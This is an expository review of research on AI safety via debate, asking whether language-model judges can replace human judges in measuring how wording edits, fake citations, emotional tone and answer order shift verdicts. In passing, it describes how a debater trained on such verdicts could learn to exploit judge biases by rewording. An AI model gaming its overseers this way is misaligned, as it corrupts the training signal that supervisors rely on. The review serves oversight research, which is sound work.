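# Using Language-Model Judges in Place of Human Judges to Test How Argument Edits Change Verdicts

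## Why verdict stability matters, and what a model judge would stand in for

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (OpenAI, 2018) introduced the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. One system recommends Alaska. The other recommends Bali, which sounds convincing because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, a problem the traveller had not considered, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until neither system has a point left that would change the judge's mind. The traveller, who is the judge, then only has to decide whether the last point holds, without researching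 either place.

The judge's choice is the verdict, and developers would use verdicts as a training signal, rewarding the system that wins. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) hypothesize that when both sides play as well as possible, the argument a human finds most convincing will lead to a true and useful answer. The training depends on this hypothesis because nothing else in it pushes the debaters towards the truth. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier of the judge. A judge who drops a bias once an opponent exposes it will reward honest debaters, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias repeated will teach the debaters to repeat it. Their intuition was that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people are above it.

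Part of that ability is giving the same verdict when only the wording changes. Suppose someone rewrites the case for Bali in more technical language, with the same facts and reasons, and the traveller switches from Alaska to Bali. An ideal judge would ignore the rewrite, since it added no information. One such switch spoils only one holiday, but in training the damage accumulates, because a system that wins by rewording is rewarded for it and will do more of it.

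Here, an edit is a deliberate change to an argument while the rest of the debate stays fixed. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the claims and evidence unchanged. Testing whether such edits change people's verdicts takes many human judges, so researchers are tempted to use model judges instead. These are language models, like those behind chatbots, that read the same arguments and give a verdict.

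### Two meanings of stability

The literature on debate uses the word "stability" for two different properties, and a study of one is not a test of the other.

The theoretical meaning of verdict stability comes from prover-estimator debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces this set of rules to fix a weakness in earlier versions of debate, in which a debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to attack, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that nobody can check. Suppose a quick test shows both debaters that a very large number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten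 intervals, and asserts that each contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but cannot say which.

Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent, called the estimator, an easier job. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to assign each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves down to that subclaim. At the bottom, a human judge decides one small point. The prover earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can locate it, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover will earn little by challenging any of them because the error is so small.

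This has a cost for honest provers, whose arguments must also survive a little doubt about every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the condition ρ-stability. Start from the correct answers to the subclaims, and let each answer be wrong with probability at most ε, in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the answer to the main claim changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ means a sturdy argument. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority, so ε = 1/4 is enough to overturn the claim with certainty, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 50 steps is more fragile. In the worst case, exactly one step is always wrong, so a 2% chance of error in each step can make the proof fail with certainty, and ρ is 50. This matters for training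 because the number of debates needed before a useful signal appears grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug claim and 125,000 for the proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to make their protocol useful. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the protocol will also reject some true ones. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The current version corrects the definition by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

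The experimental meaning of stability concerns a text and its reader, not the probabilities of subclaims. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the section on human supervision in a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes stability as the requirement that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs. In an experiment on debate transcripts, this means that a small edit to the text should not change the verdict.

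Neither property implies the other. Suppose a debater argues that most trials support a drug, citing 40 favourable trials out of 60. Ten of the 40 would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so the argument is fairly stable in the theoretical sense. A judge might still accept it in plain English and reject it when the same figures are presented in statistical jargon. Conversely, a judge who trusts anything that looks like a proof will accept every paraphrase of a correct 50-step proof, so the verdict is stable even though a single false step would invalidate the proof.

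The two meanings of stability are connected at the bottom of a prover-estimator debate, where the theorem takes the human answer to the last small claim as ground truth. If rewording that claim changes the answer, the guarantee fails no matter how stable the argument above it is. Meaning-preserving edits can test this assumption about people, but they cannot estimate ρ, because that requires changing which subclaims are true or how probable they are.

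### What researchers have asked for, and what exists

UK AISI asks for experiments with human subjects on how small perturbations affect scalable oversight protocols, the family of supervision methods that includes debate. It lists this among new questions on which it was "not aware of prior work". In the same agenda, it notes that nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically and asks for a trial with human participants.

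As early as 2019, when language models could not yet hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell called for human experiments in which people would play both debaters and the judge. Their informal trials showed that a judge can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. In one debate on theoretical computer science, a lay judge mistook the liar for the honest debater because the judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Language models can now debate, and researchers are tempted to use them in place of the human judge.

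Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) have since supplied part of the missing evidence in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of these, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or an early point that the reader might fixate on. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

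This is direct evidence that presentation can sway human judges even when an opponent can reply, but it is weaker evidence about small edits. Liu and colleagues regenerated whole speeches, gave the long-winded side an additional supporting reason, and deliberately put bad reasoning into the fallacy condition. The jargon condition comes closest to a meaning-preserving edit, and its estimate was 7.2 points with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8, which is compatible with no effect. AISI's question about small perturbations therefore remains largely open.

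### The attraction of model judges

Human judges are slow and cost money, though how much this matters depends on the study. Liu and colleagues paid each reader a base rate of $4.50 for about 15 minutes of reading and judging. With 369 readers, they could detect the pooled effect but not the separate effect of any of the four styles. Halving the width of the confidence intervals would take about four times as many readers, or less than $7,000 in base pay, which a funded laboratory can afford.

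Testing many edits with human judges is expensive. Estimating how readers split on a single edited debate, to within about ten percentage points either way, takes roughly 100 people. At that rate, 200 edited debates would need 20,000 readers and $90,000, before anyone had read the unedited versions. Debates that call for expert judges would cost even more. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as simulated participants in behavioural research, describes simulated responses as appealing because they are cheap and almost instantaneous.

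A model judge can also read each version of a debate with no memory of the other, which a person can't do however large the study's budget. Someone shown the edited version second will remember the original, which is a good reason to give each participant a single debate, as Liu and colleagues did. That design can show that the share of verdicts differs between groups of readers, but not whether any particular reader would have changed her mind. Liu and colleagues also had six models judge all 68 debates, with no memory carried over between readings. This produced 408 verdicts, more than the human study collected.

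Repeated readings also show how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same unedited text. Without that figure, an experimenter may attribute changes to an edit that would have happened anyway. However, even a thousand readings by one model only measure that model's verdicts more precisely, and provide no further evidence about how people judge.

### Pilot, supplement and replacement

Hullman and colleagues separate three ways of using simulated participants, and each has a counterpart in debate research.

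A pilot is a preliminary run with model judges that shapes a later human study. It might reveal that the instructions are confusing, or help to choose 20 promising edits from a list of 200. Evidence about people still has to come from the human study. That study will expose an edit that moves the models but not people, although testing it wastes some readers' time. An edit that would have swayed people but doesn't move the models is harder to discover, because it may never reach a human reader. Liu and colleagues used this type of screen, keeping a manipulated debate only if at least one of their six models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Their 8.6-point figure therefore describes edits already selected for working on at least one model.

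Using model verdicts as a supplement means combining them with human verdicts in a single estimate about people. People judge some of the edits, and the models judge those same edits along with many others. The edits judged by both form the paired set, which shows how far the models are off, and calibration uses it to correct the model results. According to Hullman and colleagues, calibration keeps the models' errors from biasing the estimate as long as its stated assumptions hold, but the savings depend on how well the models predict human responses.

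Replacement goes further, because researchers check that models and people agree on some edits and then treat model verdicts on new edits as if people had given them, with no correction. Hullman and colleagues accept this reasoning for exploration but reject it for confirming a hypothesis. They cite a comparison across 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model judge that performed this way would agree with people about most of the edits that change human verdicts, but would also report an effect for most of the edits that don't.

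A model judge can match human verdicts most of the time and still get the effect of an edit wrong. If it errs mainly on the edited version of a debate, it will show an effect that people do not. If it misjudges the original and edited versions equally often and in the same direction, the errors cancel out and the difference between them is still correct.

### When the real judge is a model

All three uses assume that people will judge in the finished system, and that assumption may be false. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the eventual judges should be humans or models trained from a small number of human judgements. The judge in its first experiment was instead an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters chose them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate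 as a way to produce the reward labels used in training, where human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

If a developer intends to use a model judge, that model's sensitivity to edits is the target of the study, not a substitute for it. The developer can measure it directly, as often as necessary, without a paired set or calibration. The test must use the same model, version and instructions as the finished system, because any other model would again be a substitute. Human judgement may still be needed to establish whether the verdicts are correct, which is a separate question from whether they are stable.

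The same results can therefore be stronger evidence for some readers than for others. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models weaker than the debaters as "stand-ins for human judges". On every type of task, these judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had been randomly assigned an answer to defend. A developer who plans to use a similar model as the judge can treat this result as a measurement of the system itself, but for one who plans to employ people, it is a prediction that still needs to be tested with human judges.

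## Measuring how far an edit moves a verdict, in people and in models

A change of verdict counts against a judge only if the edit gave no good reason for it. So before showing the edited text to any judge, an experimenter has to decide how an ideal judge would react, which depends on the kind of edit.

### Three kinds of edit

One reply in the holiday debate is that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A meaning-preserving edit might reword this as "with expedited service, the passport will arrive in two weeks". The edit adds no information, so the verdict should stay the same.

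An edit can make a reply more persuasive without adding evidence, for example by adding "as every seasoned traveller knows" to the claim that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The reply sounds more authoritative, but the judge has no better reason to believe it, so the verdict should not change. Fake citations, emotional language and made-up claims of majority support work the same way.

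A small edit in wording can also change the meaning a lot. If "two weeks" becomes "two months", the passport may arrive after the holiday. The judge should take this into account, and should switch to Alaska if its verdict depended on the passport.

A study needs some of these meaning-changing edits because a judge who ignores the text would pass every other test. For example, a model that always picks the first speaker never reacts to a paraphrase or a fake citation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for model judges, therefore includes edits that change the right answer and should change the verdict, as well as paraphrases, which should not affect the judge's score.

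Real edits do not always fit into one kind. A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer is worthless if the debater made it up, but a reader who has grounds to believe it may be right to give it some weight. Whether a rewrite preserves meaning also needs checking. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos and informal spelling using rules that leave the content words in place, but they did not ask people whether the meaning had stayed the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that some rewrites meant to change only the emotional tone flipped the verdicts of almost every model judge, while others flipped almost none. Either the cases where almost every judge flipped were hard for any model, or the rewrites had changed more than the tone, and only human judgements could tell which. It is therefore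 worth having a few people compare each edited passage with its original before treating a flip as an error.

### What a comparison of groups can show

The verdict shift is the share of verdicts for one side after the edit minus the share before it, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the same judge gives a different verdict after the edit. Because people remember what they have read, human studies usually compare separate groups of readers. This comparison measures the verdict shift but leaves the flip rate largely unknown.

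Suppose 58% of the people who read the original debate choose Alaska, against 50% of those who read the edited version. The verdict shift is 8 points away from Alaska. Now imagine that 100 readers could somehow judge both versions afresh. Let x be the number who would move from Alaska to Bali, and y the number who would move from Bali to Alaska. Alaska loses 8 readers overall, so x − y = 8, and the total number of flips is

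x + y = 8 + 2y.

This is smallest when nobody moves towards Alaska, so that y = 0 and the flip rate is 8%. It is largest when y is as large as possible. Only 42 readers chose Bali to begin with, so y cannot exceed 42, which gives a flip rate of 8 + 84 = 92%. Both extremes produce exactly the same result in a comparison of groups:

| Out of 100 readers | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska both times | 50 | 8 |
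| Bali both times | 42 | 0 |
| Alaska, then Bali | 8 | 50 |
| Bali, then Alaska | 0 | 42 |
| Flip rate | 8% | 92% |

If a share p chooses one side before the edit and a share q chooses that side after it, the flip rate lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

A verdict shift of zero is weak evidence that an edit left individual readers' verdicts unchanged. If both versions split readers evenly, anywhere from none to all of them could have switched sides had they read the other version. This matters for training because a debater could learn which debates an edit helps in and use it only in those.

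Researchers can narrow the range by calculating the shift separately for each debate. If an edit moves verdicts 30 points towards Alaska in one debate and 30 points towards Bali in another, the average shift is zero, but at least 30% of the readers must have responded differently to the edited version. This method requires many readers per debate, because chance differences between small groups also look like shifts.

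Some of those readers might also have changed their verdict if they had reread the original. This is hard to measure because people remember their first reading, so a human study rarely shows how much of the change is ordinary inconsistency.

### Separating an edit from random variation

With a model judge, an experimenter can count flips directly, but the edit does not cause all of them, because models can give different verdicts on identical text. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero does not always prevent this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, two runs on the same pair disagreed about a third of the time, for an average disagreement of 6.4% across all 50.

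The usual way of handling this comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CALM, a benchmark that tests model judges for 12 biases. In most of the tests, the judge chooses between two answers to a question. It sees the original pair twice and an altered version once, for example with a fake citation in the worse answer. The paper reports a consistency rate, which is how often the judge repeats its verdict on the original pair, and a robustness rate, which is how often the verdict stays the same after the alteration. This section calls the consistency rate repeat agreement.

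Their results show why both numbers are necessary. When a note described the supposed identity of one answer's author, such as a woman or a refugee, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.5% of its verdicts. It repeated only 85.6% of its verdicts on unaltered pairs (a figure from a larger set of the same kind of questions), so the changes after the note are not evidence of a bias affecting one verdict in seven. An emotional rewrite had a much clearer effect. GPT-4-Turbo kept 65.3% of its verdicts after the rewrite, but repeated 99.0% on the same questions when nothing was altered.

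Lukassen and colleagues show how to combine the two rates. Let C be repeat agreement, R the rate of unchanged verdicts after the edit, and b the share of cases that the edit truly flips. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and that chance reverses a verdict with probability 1 − C whether or not the edit has already flipped it. A verdict then ends up unchanged in two ways. Either neither the edit nor chance reverses it, with probability (1 − b)C, or both do and it returns to where it started, with probability b(1 − C). Adding these gives

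R = (1 − b)C + b(1 − C) = C − b(2C − 1),

and therefore

C − R = b(2C − 1).

For a judge with C = 0.92 and R = 0.85, the raw flip rate is 15%, but b = (C − R)/(2C − 1) = 0.07/0.84, or about 8%. Out of 1,000 cases, the edit reverses about 83 verdicts, and chance switches about 7 of those back. Chance also reverses about 73 of the remaining 917. The experimenter therefore sees about 150 changed verdicts, only about half of them caused by the edit.

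The formula's weak point is its assumption that chance and the edit act independently. In the Gemini experiment, all the random variation came from a fifth of the cases, and these close calls may also be the easiest for an edit to flip. If so, chance undoes the edit's flips more often than the formula allows, and b is larger than 8%. If every chance reversal undid one of the edit's flips, b would be 23%. If the edit mainly flips verdicts that are otherwise firm, the formula overcorrects. Lukassen and colleagues therefore report the simple difference C − R, which is 7% here. It cannot overstate the edit's effect as long as chance affects both versions in the same way.

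That condition can fail too. Suppose a judge is equally likely to choose either side of a debate, and an edit makes it choose Bali every time. A verdict on the edited version will match an earlier verdict on the original half the time, as often as two verdicts on the original match each other. C − R is therefore zero, even though the share of verdicts for Bali has risen from 50% to 100%. Running both versions several times and comparing the shares for each debate would reveal the change. If a study needs a single verdict per version, it can use the majority of several runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI judges on 29 tasks and found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability.

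A very inconsistent judge is of little use even after correction. At C = 0.5, the factor 2C − 1 is zero and b cannot be recovered. In *JudgeSense*, a study of how model judges react to reworded instructions, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) do not interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90. They adopted this rule after a misconfigured pilot with repeat agreement of 0.864 hid the entire effect they were looking for. One of their judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, repeated only 67% of its ratings of summary coherence. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement to 61.6%, a drop that looks small mainly because agreement was already so low.

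An experimenter also has to decide how large an effect matters. Statistical significance alone is a poor guide, because if a judge almost always gives the same verdict when rerun, even a handful of changed verdicts is significant. Lukassen and colleagues call a reaction a bias only if the entire 95% confidence interval is above 5 changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) also subtracts the disagreement between identical runs and uses a 5% threshold fixed in advance.

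### What edits do to recent model judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five models from 2026. CALM's released data always listed the better answer first, which made a model that favours the first position look accurate, so they shuffled the order. CALM had also padded only the worse answer with extra words, so they added a test that padded the better one. They gave each judge 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

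The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed, beyond those that change when the judging is simply repeated. The last row instead counts the flaws that the judge overlooked, again beyond chance, because breaking the reasoning of the better answer should change the verdict.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
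| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Add a fake citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Add a fake citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Give either answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Break the better answer's reasoning (flaws overlooked) | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |

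The 2026 judges hardly react to the order of the answers, the best-known weakness of model judges, but emotional tone moves their verdicts about as much as it moved GPT-4o's, or more. Some edits also move them in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fake citation in the worse answer raised that answer's share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 12 points but lowered its share of the 2026 judges' verdicts by 14 to 36 points. A researcher would therefore conclude that fake citations help a debater if the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that they hurt if it was any of the 2026 models. The newer judges' reaction may be sensible, since Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of the invented citations were implausible, and that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges were wrong to penalize the invented ones.

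These reversals are a good reason to apply each edit to both sides. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%, because the models avoided answers with citations. In a debate study, a judge with a similar bias could appear robust if the edit were tested only on the dishonest side.

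The probabilities also show changes that a flip rate misses. For four of the edits, including fake citations and emotional tone, about a fifth of the prompts moved the typical model's probability by more than 10 points without changing its verdict. In most of the tests, 30% of close verdicts (those given with a probability below 0.6) flipped, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Evenly matched debates will therefore produce a higher flip rate than lopsided ones, even with the same judge and edits.

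Order still affects verdicts on harder material. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the two answers in each comparison in LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. These are raw flip rates, so they may include some random variation, which partly explains why they exceed the figures for the 2026 judges in the table. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to order (correlation −0.96).

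Ryu and colleagues' experiment comes closest of these to testing a purely meaning-preserving edit. They took 3,822 short responses to questions about two named people and asked four model judges whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither. They then introduced typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation, at an intensity meant to resemble ordinary online writing. Flip rates ranged from 0.7%, for Gemma-4-12B with missing punctuation, to 12.3%, for Llama-3.1-8B with all three kinds of noise combined. The three open models ran without random sampling, so the noise must have caused their flips. The same conclusion can't be drawn for GPT-5.4, a closed model, whose flip rates of about 2% are small enough to be ordinary variation.

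The models' flips differed in direction as well as number. With typos alone, Llama moved from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and made the opposite move only twice. GPT-5.4 made 30 moves one way and 24 the other, so most of its flips cancelled out. A debate judge normally can't answer "neither", so Llama's imbalance may not carry over to debates. None of these experiments included an opponent who could reply to the edited text.

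### Many verdicts, few independent judges

Repeated runs of a model judge vary because of randomness in how the model produces text, while people disagree because they know different things, notice different points and weigh them differently. One hundred runs of a model are therefore not equivalent to 100 readers. If 58 out of 100 people choose Alaska, a model might choose it in all 100 runs.

Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model add little, even when the temperature is raised to make them more varied. When one run of a Qwen3 model was wrong about a case in LLMBar, the others were usually wrong too, with error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. The correlations for MiniMax were lower, between 0.66 and 0.71. Taking the majority of five runs of Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

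A panel of different models is better, but not by as much as its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He used 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For a panel of k judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of independent judges is

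k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many models it contained. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Panels of ten people did better on the same items, with an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli obtained this range by drawing ten labels per item from the pool and treating the people as interchangeable, so the comparison is approximate. The comparison still suggests that replacing ten people with ten models reduces the variety of errors.

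Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If they judged 100 debates, their 1,000 verdicts would be equivalent to about 350 independent verdicts, and a confidence interval that treated all 1,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges.

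There is less agreement about how to make a panel more diverse. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and his three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a clear family difference on one dataset, but its ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent judges. Using several families is therefore sensible, but researchers should measure the correlation between judges' errors instead of assuming that models from different families make different mistakes.

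All these correlations describe errors in verdicts, but an edit study measures changes in verdicts. Two judges could make the same mistakes on the original debates and still react differently to an edit. Evidence from Lukassen and colleagues suggests that the reactions overlap too. In their statistical model, the prompts most likely to flip the typed decision models were also most likely to flip the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. Ten models reacting to the same edit is much weaker evidence than ten independent experiments.

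An experimenter also has to vary the instructions, because an effect may appear under one prompt but not another. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. After they subtracted the judges' ordinary inconsistency, agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated summaries from one to five and by 5.7 points when judges checked facts. It fell by 3.4 or 4.5 points, depending on the task, when judges chose between two texts, which is closer to judging a debate. Once the researchers allowed for seven of the judges coming from one company, only the losses on summaries and facts clearly exceeded their threshold of 2 points. Rewording a debate judge's instructions could change about as many verdicts as a weak edit does.

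The order of the debaters and the version of the model should also be varied, because position mattered a lot on LLMBar and GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted to fake citations very differently from the newer judges. Three wordings of the instructions, two orders and four models from different families and dates make 24 combinations. Judging the original and edited debate once under each combination is more informative than running one combination 24 times. The two versions should always be compared under the same combination, since otherwise the effect of a change in prompt or model could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The original should also be judged twice under each combination, because models differ in how often they repeat their own verdicts.

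## Checking whether people and models react to the same rewordings

The experiments on recent model judges measure how often an edit changes a model's verdict, but only models read the edited texts, so the results cannot show whether people would have changed their verdicts too. Testing that requires giving people and models the same original and edited versions. Survey research, moral psychology and law each have a few such comparisons.

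A model can pick the same side as people on most texts and still react differently when those texts are edited. Studying which edits sway people therefore requires a model that matches their sensitivity, meaning that the same edits shift its verdicts and theirs in the same direction and by about the same amount.

### Four outcomes for each edit

Suppose researchers try 100 edits on a large group of people and on three model judges, and record whether each edit moves the verdicts by more than chance would. Twenty of the edits move the people's verdicts. The counts below are invented.

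| | Model A | Model B | A model that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People move, model moves | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| People move, model does not | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| People do not move, model moves | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Neither moves | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Edits that move the model | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Edits with the same result as people | 92 | 68 | 80 |

Models A and B are as sensitive as people on average, since each changes its verdict on 20 edits, as people do. But if researchers used the models to choose 20 edits for a human study, Model A's list would contain 16 that change people's verdicts, and Model B's only four. Twenty edits drawn at random would also contain about four, so Model B's choices are no better than chance. The overall rate of agreement is also misleading. The model that never changes its verdict agrees with people on 80 edits, more than Model B does, yet it can't identify any edit that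 changes people's verdicts. A study should therefore publish all four counts.

The four counts don't show which way verdicts moved. An edit could move people and a model in opposite directions, as fake citations did with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges. Such an edit should be counted as a disagreement.

Sorting edits into cells also takes more readers than most studies can recruit. With 100 readers for each version of a debate, the margin of error on a verdict shift is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. A true shift of 8.6 points, the average Liu and colleagues found for their manipulated debates, would go undetected roughly three times out of four. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 770 readers per version. With smaller samples, some edits that seem to move only the model will also have an effect on people that the study missed. In that case, it is safer to pool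 edits of the same type and compare the sizes of the shifts.

### Changes of meaning that models missed

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The result encouraged the idea that models could replace participants, at least in tasks like this. In 2025, Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They claimed that the resulting model, Centaur, could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

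Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few characters or words in each. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. People and models received the same instructions, which warned that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre and that the odd words were not mistakes.

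One original scenario was "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in". Changing the neighbor to a mosquito raised the average human rating from −2.36 to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.47 to −3.28. Another edit changed a single letter, so that someone cut off an elder's beard to shave him instead of to shame him. The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the 30 scenarios, rewording switched the average human rating between ethical and unethical eight times but never switched GPT-4o-mini's.

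| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between its own ratings before and after | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |

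The high correlations for the original wording are limited evidence of close agreement between models and people. Nearly everyone considers the acts in those scenarios clearly good or clearly bad, and 29 of the 30 average human ratings were more than two points from neutral. Giving every good act one score and every bad act another would therefore have produced a correlation of about 0.99 with the human averages. The rewording moved 28 of the 30 averages to within two points of neutral. Telling good acts from bad was then no longer enough for a high correlation, and the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

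The same thing could happen with debates. If most debates in a test are lopsided, a model judge can match the human majority nearly every time without weighing the arguments as people do, so close debates are a harder test.

Centaur's training on human responses gave it no clear advantage over the Llama model it is built on. Both reacted more to the edits than the two GPT models did, but their ratings moved only about half as far as people's. With 30 scenarios and a correction for multiple comparisons, Schröder and colleagues could not show that either model's before-and-after correlation differed from the human one. They did find a difference for Llama (p = 0.007) and Centaur (p = 0.003) when they tested whether one regression line could describe how both people and the model responded to the edits.

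These edits change the meaning, so they test whether a model fails to react when it should, not whether it overreacts to a harmless paraphrase. Some of the scenarios are absurd, such as helping a neighbor paint his dog, and a model may have treated the odd word as a mistake despite the warning. A debate is more likely to contain a plausible change, such as "two months" in place of "two weeks".

Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o and the 2026 judges missed far fewer reasoning flaws than GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Repeating the moral test on a current model would take only 600 ratings, and Schröder and colleagues have published the human data. However, the scenarios and human averages may be in a current model's training data, so new rewordings with new human ratings would be a fairer test.

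A model can also seem to react as people do because it has seen the material before. *A moral Turing test*, a study of how people perceive machine-written moral judgements, reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the well-known finding that people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they must push the victim than when the act is more remote. The scenarios came from earlier research on the trolley problem, one of the most discussed thought experiments in philosophy, so the models could have learned the usual answers without being sensitive to the feature that changes people's judgements. The comparison also used responses from only 30 people.

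### Changes of format that move models more than people

Survey researchers have long known that small changes to a question can change people's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, for the same effect. They took questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center opinion survey, and made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions.

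Some of the alterations were known to sway people, such as reversing the order of the options, removing the middle option from a scale, and turning a neutral question into one that begins "Wouldn't you agree". Others were typos and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found people could cope with. Each model answered each version 50 times. A model that reacted as people do would have shifted its answers in the known direction after the first type of change and left them unchanged after the second.

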